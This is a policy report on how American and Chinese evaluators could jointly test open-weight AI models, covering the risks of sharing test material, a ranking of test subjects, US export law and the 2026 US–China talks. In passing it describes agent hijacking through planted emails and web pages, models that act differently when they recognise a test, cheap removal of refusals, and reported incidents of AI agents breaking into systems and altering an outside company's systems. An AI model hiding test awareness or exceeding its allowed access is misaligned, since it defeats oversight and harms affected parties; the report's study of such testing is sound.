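| Giving the rival a chance to do harm | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | No private model to misuse; shared machines remain a risk |

Public weights remove the risk that a partner will copy, study or misuse a model it would not otherwise have. This is important for American negotiators, because their critics would probably attack access to private models first. But public weights barely reduce two other risks.

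Joint testing can expose a tester's skill in elicitation. A tester who shares full logs shares every prompt, including any that would work on a private model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which once improved results on many tasks and has since become part of some products. The paper's April 2025 rating now looks optimistic for tests that include further training, which Z.ai credits for GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability. Knowing which training data produce such a jump would help a rival far more than knowing an effective prompt.

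The other is the task set. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains expert knowledge, and its answer key contains more. Even a harmless-looking set can help a developer who wants the model to have the dangerous ability, because it measures whether each version has improved. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure computing environments that keep test data private from the other party. But both governments would have to trust the hardware, and testing a downloaded model at home is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

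Shared protocols do much better because they consist mostly of what both sides already know. They are open to political misuse, since countries and companies have used standard-setting to advance their own interests. An American team might push for tasks on which Chinese models do badly, and a Chinese team might do the reverse. Letting each side nominate half the tasks would limit this.

Running a common protocol at home falls between the two ratings. The teams would exchange a document, some public tasks and the logs of runs on those tasks, but not share machines or the held-back tasks. The exposure would then depend mainly on what the logs contain, which the teams can control by choosing the subject. Bucknall and colleagues similarly advise concentrating joint evaluations on subjects that don't require sensitive knowledge.

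They did not try to measure the benefits, so their ratings cannot show whether a test is worthwhile. Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply, but later commentators have taken roughly similar positions. At an event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommended "selective sharing" that starts with limited and partly public information. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control. Sheehan hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

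Castro is more hopeful, and suggests joint attack exercises on advanced models with strict protection for intellectual property. He says such work requires only competence and coordination, not trust or political alignment. That is nearly true of a hijacking test on public tasks, where each side can check the other's files and transcripts, but not of a test that depends on secret tasks or private know-how, because the partner will still know them after the test.

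### Which subjects to test first

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) looked for common ground by analysing more than 40 policy and corporate documents. Common ground is a sensible basis for choosing discussion topics, but it is not enough for choosing joint tests. Both governments worry about biological weapons, for example, yet neither could safely show the other its best test questions. A ranking of subjects for joint testing has to weigh the likely gain from each test against the sensitive information it would reveal.

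| Order | Subject | Gain from testing together | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent hijacking | High | Low with public attacks |
| 2 | Safeguards in several languages | Fairly high | Low for everyday crime and privacy |
| 3 | Deception and awareness of being tested | High but uncertain | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Removing refusals by further training | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5 | Building exploits and attacking networks | High | High |
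| 6 | Biological and chemical weapons | Very high in principle | Very high |

Agent hijacking is the first thing to test jointly because companies in both countries sell agents that read strangers' emails and web pages, and because success is easy to define. The tasks are public, and a Chinese team could check a claim that has damaged DeepSeek's reputation. Public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's test, so if the two teams used only those, they could spend a month confirming a success rate of zero. Including weaker models and writing some new attacks together would help. Each team should keep its best methods for generating attacks private, because CAISI and UK AISI found that attacks designed for a particular model can succeed far more often than standard ones, and the methods might also work on closed models.

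The second subject for joint testing is multilingual safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues write that global cooperation could be especially useful for evaluation in many languages, because no country has all the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge. The Network's work also shows what a joint team could look for, such as answers that give a warning and then harmful help, which an evaluator who doesn't read the language well might miss. The prompts can cover fraud, theft and privacy, so they need not contain military secrets. This subject ranks below hijacking because people have to grade the answers, and American and Chinese graders may disagree about which are acceptable. The graders would have to leave out politics and write examples of good and bad answers before they began.

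Deception and awareness of being tested could easily deserve a higher place. Sheehan named both the evaluation of loss-of-control risks and models that behave differently when they recognise a test as good subjects for technical exchange. The tests need no weapons knowledge, but the methods are less settled than those for hijacking, so it is harder to write a scoring rule in advance. Publishing a test could also lead developers, even unintentionally, to train models that are better at hiding that they recognise a test. In a small first project, both teams could give the same downloaded model an obvious test and a disguised version of it, and compare how much its behaviour changes.

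The teams would learn less from removing a model's refusals, since several groups have already shown that this is cheap. A joint test could still establish how the cost differs between, say, GLM-5.3 and Beam 1.0, and whether a developer's attempts to make its safeguards harder to remove have worked. The teams would have to keep the modified weights and the training recipe to themselves, and it would be hard to check that they had.

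Governments need reliable results on exploit building more than on any other subject, and the public ExploitBench tasks allow a limited comparison. Each team could run them with a plain harness and exchange scores without logs. These scores would understate what a skilled attacker could get from the model, and without the logs the teams could not explain why their scores differed. Full cooperation would fix both problems, but it would require each side to reveal how it gets the most out of a model in a cyberattack, which is close to revealing how it would carry one out.

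Biology comes last for the same reason, and because a leaked task set could help someone working for neither government. The two teams could safely compare refusal rates on public questions, but those rates are a poor measure of how dangerous an open-weight model is. Each country would still have to test alone, with its own questions, whether the model knows enough to help make a weapon.

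## What US law allows

No federal law in force in early December 2026 appears to forbid CAISI from testing an open-weight model with Chinese evaluators. The legal questions are about what the American team shares, who receives it, and whether it was already public. A hijacking test on public tasks would raise few of them. A test using unpublished attack tools could need a licence, even if both teams had downloaded the same model.

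### Published weights and unpublished tools

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product, but not published material. *§ 734.7 Published*, as it appeared in the eCFR, the government's online text, in August 2026, treats unclassified software or technology as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exceptions are some encryption software and computer files for making guns.

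An American evaluator can therefore send a Chinese colleague the weights of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Beam 1.0 or gpt-oss without a licence. The case for Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly less clear because Moonshot's terms are stricter, but they limit commercial use more than copying, so the weights probably still count as published.

The only US export control written specifically for model weights also did not cover open-weight models. It was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and applied to certain advanced closed models, according to the Federal Register. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The agency formally rescinded the rule, along with the control on weights, in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

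Commerce can still restrict a closed model at short notice. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce had lifted the controls by 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). A similar letter about gpt-oss would achieve little, because the published weights are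 outside the EAR and people worldwide already have copies.

Kimi's public release does not make the evaluators' own materials public, such as a private test harness, a held-back task set or a note on how to get better results from the model. If CAISI modified GLM-5.3 so that it no longer refused requests and kept the new weights to itself, those weights would also be unpublished.

Sending unpublished material to China is an export. Showing unpublished technology or source code to a Chinese citizen in Maryland can also count as one. BIS calls this a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents are exempt.

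Not every export needs a licence. BIS lists sensitive items on its Commerce Control List and puts nearly everything else under the EAR into a class called EAR99. Americans can usually send EAR99 items to China without a licence. A harness that gives an office agent fake emails to read would probably be EAR99, as would a set of Mandarin prompts about fraud. The sender would still need a licence if the recipient was on a restricted list, or if the sender knew of a forbidden use. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), BIS stressed these "catch-all" controls, which depend on what the exporter knows, in a May 2025 policy statement.

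The definition of "published" also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that someone submits to foreign co-authors, intending to make it public if a journal accepts it. American evaluators could therefore send a draft task set to Shanghai for comments before the paper came out. A held-back set would qualify only if the team intended to release it later. A separate exemption covers the results of fundamental research meant for publication, but not unpublished tools that a researcher brings to the project.

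Anyone unsure whether the EAR apply to an item can ask BIS, which alone makes that decision. Its answer does not determine whether another agency's rules apply, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

The simplest way for evaluators to comply with the EAR is to publish everything before sharing it. This works well for hijacking tasks, but badly for held-back test sets and worse for anything that explains how to carry out an attack.

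### The Entity List

BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may supply only under special conditions. It includes two organisations that matter for joint testing. BIS added Zhipu (Z.ai) and several affiliates in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and the Beijing Academy of AI in March. Officials said in the Federal Register notice that the academy had tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

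The academy called the decision unjustified, saying that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Neither point addresses the accusation about military work. However, Americans can read and use the academy's public research without a licence, which helps a potential partner.

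An Entity List listing restricts what Americans send to an organisation. It does not stop them from downloading its models, testing them, criticising them in public or attending conferences with its staff. CAISI broke no Entity List rule when it downloaded GLM-5.2 or used the maths prompt supplied by Zhipu (Z.ai), because it was receiving material from the company.

Sending the Beijing Academy anything subject to the EAR requires a licence, even if it is a harmless EAR99 item. CAISI could probably email an unpublished test harness to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence, but it would need one to send the same harness to the Academy. BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

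The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) make it harder to warn a developer on the Entity List about an attack before publishing it. If evaluators found a new way to hijack agents built on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the details might count as technology under the EAR, and Zhipu is on the list. The American team might have to apply for a licence to share them, or publish a general warning and give Zhipu no more detail than the public gets.

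A BIS exception allows Americans to release some low-sensitivity technology and software to listed organisations while developing a standard, provided that they intend to publish the standard. Experts from CAISI and the Beijing Academy could probably use this exception to draft a common testing protocol as a public standard. It is less likely to cover the logs of a particular test.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Concordia AI were apparently not on the list at the end of 2025. BIS adds names throughout the year, so an American team would have to check each partner on the day it sent anything. It would also have to ask who else would receive the material. Concordia wrote its framework for open-weight models with people from Z.ai (Zhipu). That is legal, but CAISI could not send Concordia a private harness knowing that Zhipu would receive it.

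The restrictions may soon also cover unlisted foreign organisations that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS adopted a rule to this effect in September 2025. It has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, in line with the trade truce with China, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Sharing a board member or doing joint research with a listed body would not be enough to trigger the rule, because it is based on ownership.

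A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds names to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote (Federal Register, 2025). A Commerce Secretary who wanted CAISI to work with the Beijing Academy could not remove the academy from the list alone.

### Hacking, nuclear and military material

An item can also be outside the EAR because a stricter law covers it. Part 734 of the EAR, for example, leaves defence articles and services to the State Department. These other laws and the EAR's own rules on hacking tools largely determine which dangerous subjects US and Chinese evaluators could test together.

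For cyber tests, the key term is "intrusion software", which roughly means a program designed to get past a computer's defences and then take data or make the machine run someone else's instructions. Many working exploits fit that description. Since 2022 BIS has controlled software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. Published tools can still be shared, so both teams could use Cybench and ExploitBench.

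The logs are a bigger legal problem than the tasks. When a model succeeds on ExploitBench, the log contains a working attack and often the reasoning that led to it. If unpublished, such a log might count as technology for developing intrusion software, and CAISI might need a licence to send it to Shanghai. A private harness designed to produce exploits would more clearly count as such technology.

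BIS has a licence exception for much ordinary security work. It excludes Chinese government users and covers other users in China only in limited cases, so it is doubtful that a state-backed laboratory would qualify. The control on technology does not cover reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, so the evaluators could tell Google if a model found a new flaw in Chrome during a joint test.

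The limits on nuclear tasks are much tighter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever writes it, until the government declassifies it. An answer key that shows whether a model's weapon design would work could therefore be secret even if a civilian evaluator wrote it. CAISI could not lawfully give such material to a Chinese partner. The Energy Department also requires specific permission for many kinds of help to China's civil nuclear activities, though not for sharing public information. A joint team could still ask models questions from a public nuclear benchmark.

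Biology has no equivalent rule that makes information secret automatically, but the EAR control some technology for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the State Department controls technical data on biological and chemical weapons. Sharing a public set of refusal questions would be fine. An unpublished protocol for checking whether a model's instructions work would need legal review before it was shared with a partner.

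The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations also cover "defence services", which include helping foreigners to develop or use weapons and training foreign forces. The department's policy is to deny licences to provide these services to China. Testing whether a commercial office agent can be hijacked should not count as a defence service, but helping a Chinese military laboratory to test a model for a weapons system almost certainly would. Using only public information might not fully exempt the work, because the rules cover the help itself.

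BIS also requires Americans to get a licence before supporting chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes, or Chinese military intelligence, even if they hand over nothing that the EAR cover. This makes Zhipu an especially risky partner, because the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the CCP devote an annex of their November report to the company and the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

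### What binds CAISI

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI examines closed models under voluntary agreements. CAISI has no general power to demand access to those models, but that hardly matters for joint testing of open-weight models. NIST's general mandate to study measurement and help develop standards seems broad enough to cover comparing test methods with foreign experts.

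Like other federal agencies, CAISI would have to consult the State Department before concluding a binding international agreement. A non-binding work plan would be easier to arrange, though the government might have to report an important one to Congress. Bucknall and colleagues observe that academics who work with geopolitical rivals have detailed public guidance on checking partners and controlled subjects, while governments manage the same risks through opaque processes. An academic might therefore find it easier than a CAISI official to learn what is permitted.

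The US–China Science and Technology Agreement does not prohibit joint testing, but CAISI could not easily present a test of frontier models as work under it. The two governments first signed the agreement in 1979 and renewed it on 13 December 2024 for five years, starting that August. The American side narrowed the new version to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which by the US government's definition include AI.

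Congress funds CAISI through NIST's annual appropriation. CAISI's budget is probably enough for a small joint test but not for a large programme on top of its other duties. Congress could also stop the work with a rider, a condition in a spending law that bars an agency from using its money for a stated purpose.

Since 2011, Congress has used a rider to bar NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a later law specifically authorises it. NASA can also proceed if it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress, at least 30 days beforehand, that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. The rider does not cover NIST, and no comparable rule appears to bind it.

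The rider, often called a NASA ban, also names the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, in recent versions, the National Space Council. In 2011 Congress's auditors found that the White House science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department had argued that Congress could not use the rider to stop the president's diplomacy. The dispute could matter again if senior CAISI officials move to the White House as planned. If they joined the science office, the rider might bar them from meeting Chinese officials, which they were free to do at NIST.

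### Bills before Congress

Several bills would change the law, but none of the standalone bills below appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would require federal officials to keep a list of AI products from China and other adversary countries, and would generally bar agencies from buying or using them. It includes exceptions for research, testing and evaluation, so CAISI could keep downloading DeepSeek's models, although its officials might have to justify each case.

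Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, is a far greater threat to joint testing. It would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China, and AI research by Americans with a broad group of Chinese institutions. The import ban could make it illegal even to download GLM-5.3 in the United States, and the research ban could cover most of the likely partners. It is less clear how the bill would apply to a federal office acting on the president's instructions, but private and university evaluators would be able to do little joint testing.

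The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek and certain other Chinese AI off its systems. It allows exceptions for purposes such as research and evaluation. The restriction does not apply to the Commerce Department, so it would affect a joint test mainly by making it harder for military experts to help. Lawmakers often add stalled bills to the annual defence act, and could extend the restriction to other agencies that way.

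The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors to test models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). That would give CAISI a firmer legal basis for testing but would not necessarily allow it to work with China. Just Security also suggests inviting China to help build a neutral international testing agency, which would need far more than this bill.

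The administration could also act without Congress. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, officials floated declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models, and banning the models from government systems. More than 179 companies opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Either measure could exempt official testing, which would be sensible because the government would struggle to warn people about models its own evaluators were not allowed to run.

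### The voluntary review of new models

American developers can also submit models for government testing before release, but the review reportedly leaves out open-weight models. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

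1. Government experts build classified benchmarks for advanced cyber ability and use them to set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development crosses it. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether to call it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
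4. The developer and the government choose which trusted partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order bars using any of this to require a licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model. It does not mention open weights, and its wording would not stop the NSA's director from designating an open-weight model that crossed the threshold.

The exclusion comes from the more detailed framework that officials wrote afterwards. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico in August that the framework would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check its exact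 wording or any exceptions.

Critics think the exclusion is a mistake. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the company from the same testing.

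The usual objection is that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. That is true, but it overlooks that developers of closed models can monitor use and ban users. He could have made a better argument from the classified benchmarks, which measure a model's abilities and would be most useful before the weights are released.

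Because of the exclusion, nobody has to fit a joint test of Beam 1.0 around a secret government review. But the exclusion also removes one way American officials could have seen such a model before release. Their best cyber tasks may now be classified, in which case CAISI cannot show them to a Chinese team. If the joint test then used only public tasks, American officials could know that its results understated the danger and be unable to explain why.

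### The law applied to the three designs

The table applies when the American side is CAISI or an American evaluator working with it, and both teams test models whose weights are already public.

| Design | Clearly allowed | Would need a licence | Barred or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, results compared | Downloading and testing any open-weight model; publishing scores; discussing published reports | Sending unpublished technical results to the Beijing Academy or Zhipu | Results from classified benchmarks are barred |
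| Common protocol | Sharing published tasks, harness code and settings with anyone; usually, sending unpublished EAR99 material to an unlisted civilian partner | Any unpublished EAR material for a listed partner; many unpublished tools for generating exploits | Secret nuclear tasks are barred; full logs of successful cyberattacks are unclear |
| One mixed team | Meeting, and working together on published material | Releasing controlled technology or source code to Chinese colleagues, even in the United States | Defence services are barred in practice; unplanned sharing of elicitation know-how is unclear |

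Separate tests are nearly free of legal risk, because each team can publish its report before discussing it.

A common protocol is also workable if the teams choose the subject and partner carefully. They could post the protocol, harness and public tasks online before starting, and not exchange their held-back tasks. Logs from agent-hijacking tests would mostly show an office agent reading emails and misusing simulated tools, so CAISI could probably send them to Shanghai AI Laboratory without a licence. To share them with the Beijing Academy, it would have to publish them first or apply for permission. In exploit-building tests, the teams could avoid most of the difficulty by exchanging scores without logs.

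CAISI might have slightly more freedom than a private evaluator, because the EAR contain a licence exception for some exports that US agencies make under authorised programmes with foreign governments. CAICT might qualify as a partner because it belongs to a ministry, but Concordia is not a government body. The exception would not normally override an Entity List restriction.

A mixed team is the hardest design to keep within the law because its members could break the law just by talking to each other. An American who shows a Chinese colleague how to get a better cyber score out of Kimi may release controlled technology, even if no files are sent. An official who has worked with the classified benchmarks would also have to avoid hinting at what they contain. The team could limit its discussions to an agreed list of published material, but it would then lose much of the benefit of working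 together in person.

Moving the team abroad would not remove these problems. An American who takes a laptop with an unpublished harness to Shanghai has exported the harness. The machines there could also be a problem. BIS warned in May 2025 that merely using some of Huawei's Ascend chips could break US rules, because the company may have had them made in violation of export controls.

A rented server in a third country looks easier. BIS's November rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies large amounts of remote computing, but the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip rates at just under 16,000 units, so it would take about 750 chips to reach the threshold, and a server with eight would reach about 1% of it. The rule should not stop a small joint test in Singapore, though the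 team would still have to decide which unpublished tools to load onto the server. Before the team loaded any, CAISI could ask BIS, which is part of the same department, for a written opinion.

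## The US–China talks of 2026 and the politics around them

US law leaves room for a small joint test, but CAISI would be unlikely to start one without the administration's approval, and a state-backed Chinese laboratory would need approval from Beijing. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. By early December their governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but not to test a model together.

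### May: Beijing

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and neither government mentioned AI in its main account of the summit. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) covers trade, Taiwan and Ukraine. The next day's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) does not mention AI either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment.

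The AI agreement became public through officials' statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

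The two governments had talked about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this mainly to the channel being run by generalist diplomats and White House officials without support from technical bodies. The lack of technical support may have made the channel easier to drop, but new administrations often abandon their predecessors' channels.

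### September: Washington

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the only AI agreement that both governments put in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents, and to hold the next exchange in November.

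The White House described both in nearly the same words, except that it wrote "super intelligence" for AI and reported that the two sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese foreign ministry would go no further than to say that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. These staff might later help with joint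 testing, but nobody has announced who they will be.

### November: New York and Shenzhen

Bessent raised testing on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to his prepared text, the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as practices for keeping humans in command of the technology (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

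Bessent said the governments had "agreed" to the incident channel but only that they "expect" to exchange testing practices. The second statement is a forecast by one side, and no Chinese official appears to have repeated it.

Bessent's phrase "before their release" refers to how each country tests models that are still private, whereas the joint tests proposed for open-weight models would begin after release. An exchange of practices also would not require either side to run any tests. The Americans could hand over the Network's guide to automated evaluation, the Chinese could hand over Framework 3.0, and both could truthfully report an exchange, although both documents are already public.

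A more ambitious exchange could still help prepare for a joint test. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan asked how to build sandboxes (sealed test environments) that contain a model, according to China Daily. Officials who compared answers to that question would be discussing one of the issues a common protocol has to settle.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Washington had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times.

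Bessent gave an American version on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has less official backing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding.

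| Occasion | What both governments put in writing about AI | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing | China: a dialogue between the governments. Bessent: talks on "AI protocols" |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | White House: agreement to use the term "super intelligence" |
| New York, 10 November | Nothing | Bessent: an expected exchange of testing practices |
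| Shenzhen, 19 November | Nothing found | China: more cooperation on AI safety. Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

In their September agreement, the two governments promised an exchange in November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session between officials or testers. Kyle Chan of Brookings had hoped the November meeting would turn the talks into a regular dialogue and produce a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, but it is not clear that the meeting did either.

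Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They have tariff cuts to settle and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, so they will have less time for AI testing.

### Who would do the work

Asia Society's analysis, written in the summer before the Washington summit, also centers on Xiao's "expertise-authority gap". Asia Society finds that neither government has a single institution that can evaluate models, judge the security risks, negotiate abroad and get a decision from top leaders. Without one, it argues, even an agreement between presidents tends to produce "a channel rather than a process".

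The table applies its description of the two bureaucracies to a joint test.

| What a joint test needs | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| People who can run it | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
| Officials who can negotiate it | Treasury, State Department | Foreign ministry, commerce ministry |
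| Agencies that could object on security grounds | National Security Agency (NSA), Office of the National Cyber Director, Commerce's export-control staff | Ministries of state security and public security, the military |
| Final approval | Trump | Xi |

Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had assigned to him. But the Treasury has few people working on AI and no model testers. The testers work at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Lutnick over chip controls before playing down the disagreement in November. Bessent could promise the Chinese a joint hijacking test, but he would still need Lutnick to assign the staff.

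CAISI has also had a turbulent year. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented the new executive order. It still published assessments of Chinese models in July and September, so the pause either was short or did not cover them. Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to serious talks about evaluation but an awkward diplomatic partner, because its reports on Chinese models have sometimes become political.

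The NSA would have more weight in Washington, and it decides which models fall under the voluntary review. But it is a spy agency, which would make it an odd choice for the first meetings with Chinese testers. The Energy Department has run classified tests for nuclear risks on Anthropic's models since April 2024. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, since neither country wants such abilities to spread. That is plausible for talks about risks but less so for a joint test, because the questions would have to stay secret.

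China's foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the agencies that control AI policy. Asia Society believes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could become a central figure because he sits above the internet regulator and has influence with Xi.

Asia Society hopes the talks will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members of the China AI Safety and Development Association and give them more power. It also suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing institute, joins the Chinese delegation. His presence would be a sign that Beijing wants a technical discussion. According to Chan, even a thin dialogue shows Chinese institutions that the leadership wants contact with the Americans.

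According to Asia Society, US officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. Each side also has reasons to distrust the other's requests. For example, Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model properly without access to it, which can sound in Washington like a demand for American technology. Testing only open-weight models would avoid that dispute.

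### Pressure in Washington

Trump has been more willing to talk to Beijing about AI than to accept limits on it. After the Shenzhen summit he spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the same summit. Euronews covered the contrast with Xi under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A joint test would not impose regulation, so Trump could approve one without changing his position, but an opponent could easily present it as a first step towards the rules he rejects.

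Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators instead thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. If Chan is right, evidence that Chinese models are catching up could weaken Washington's support for talks while strengthening the case for testing those models.

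Bessent himself has become harsher about Chinese models. Ten days after his speech on testing practices, he called them dangerous and told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from them. That claim is wrong, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Blaming Chinese models for every attack will make it hard for him to propose testing American models beside them on equal terms.

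The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the CCP shows how much opposition a joint programme could face in Congress. The committees began their investigation in April and sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They reached five findings:

1. Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track.
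2. Companies choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply training data.
4. Publishing weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by the state, to make other countries dependent.
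5. The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave and how secure they are.

The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They also point to South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model.

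Their recommendations fall under five headings, which mention allies but not China: build an American alternative, know which models are running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules and work with allies.

The fifth finding could support either side of the argument over joint testing. If ordinary evaluations miss important flaws, governments need better ones, and Chinese testers might help with behaviour that appears only in Chinese. But the committees could answer that a clean result on public tasks would give Chinese models an undeserved American endorsement. A joint report on DeepSeek or GLM would have to state prominently what the testers had not covered, and even that might not satisfy critics.

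The first recommendation could incidentally help a joint programme. Current American open-weight models are weaker than the best Chinese ones, so testers have trouble choosing an evenly matched pair. A strong new American model would make that easier.

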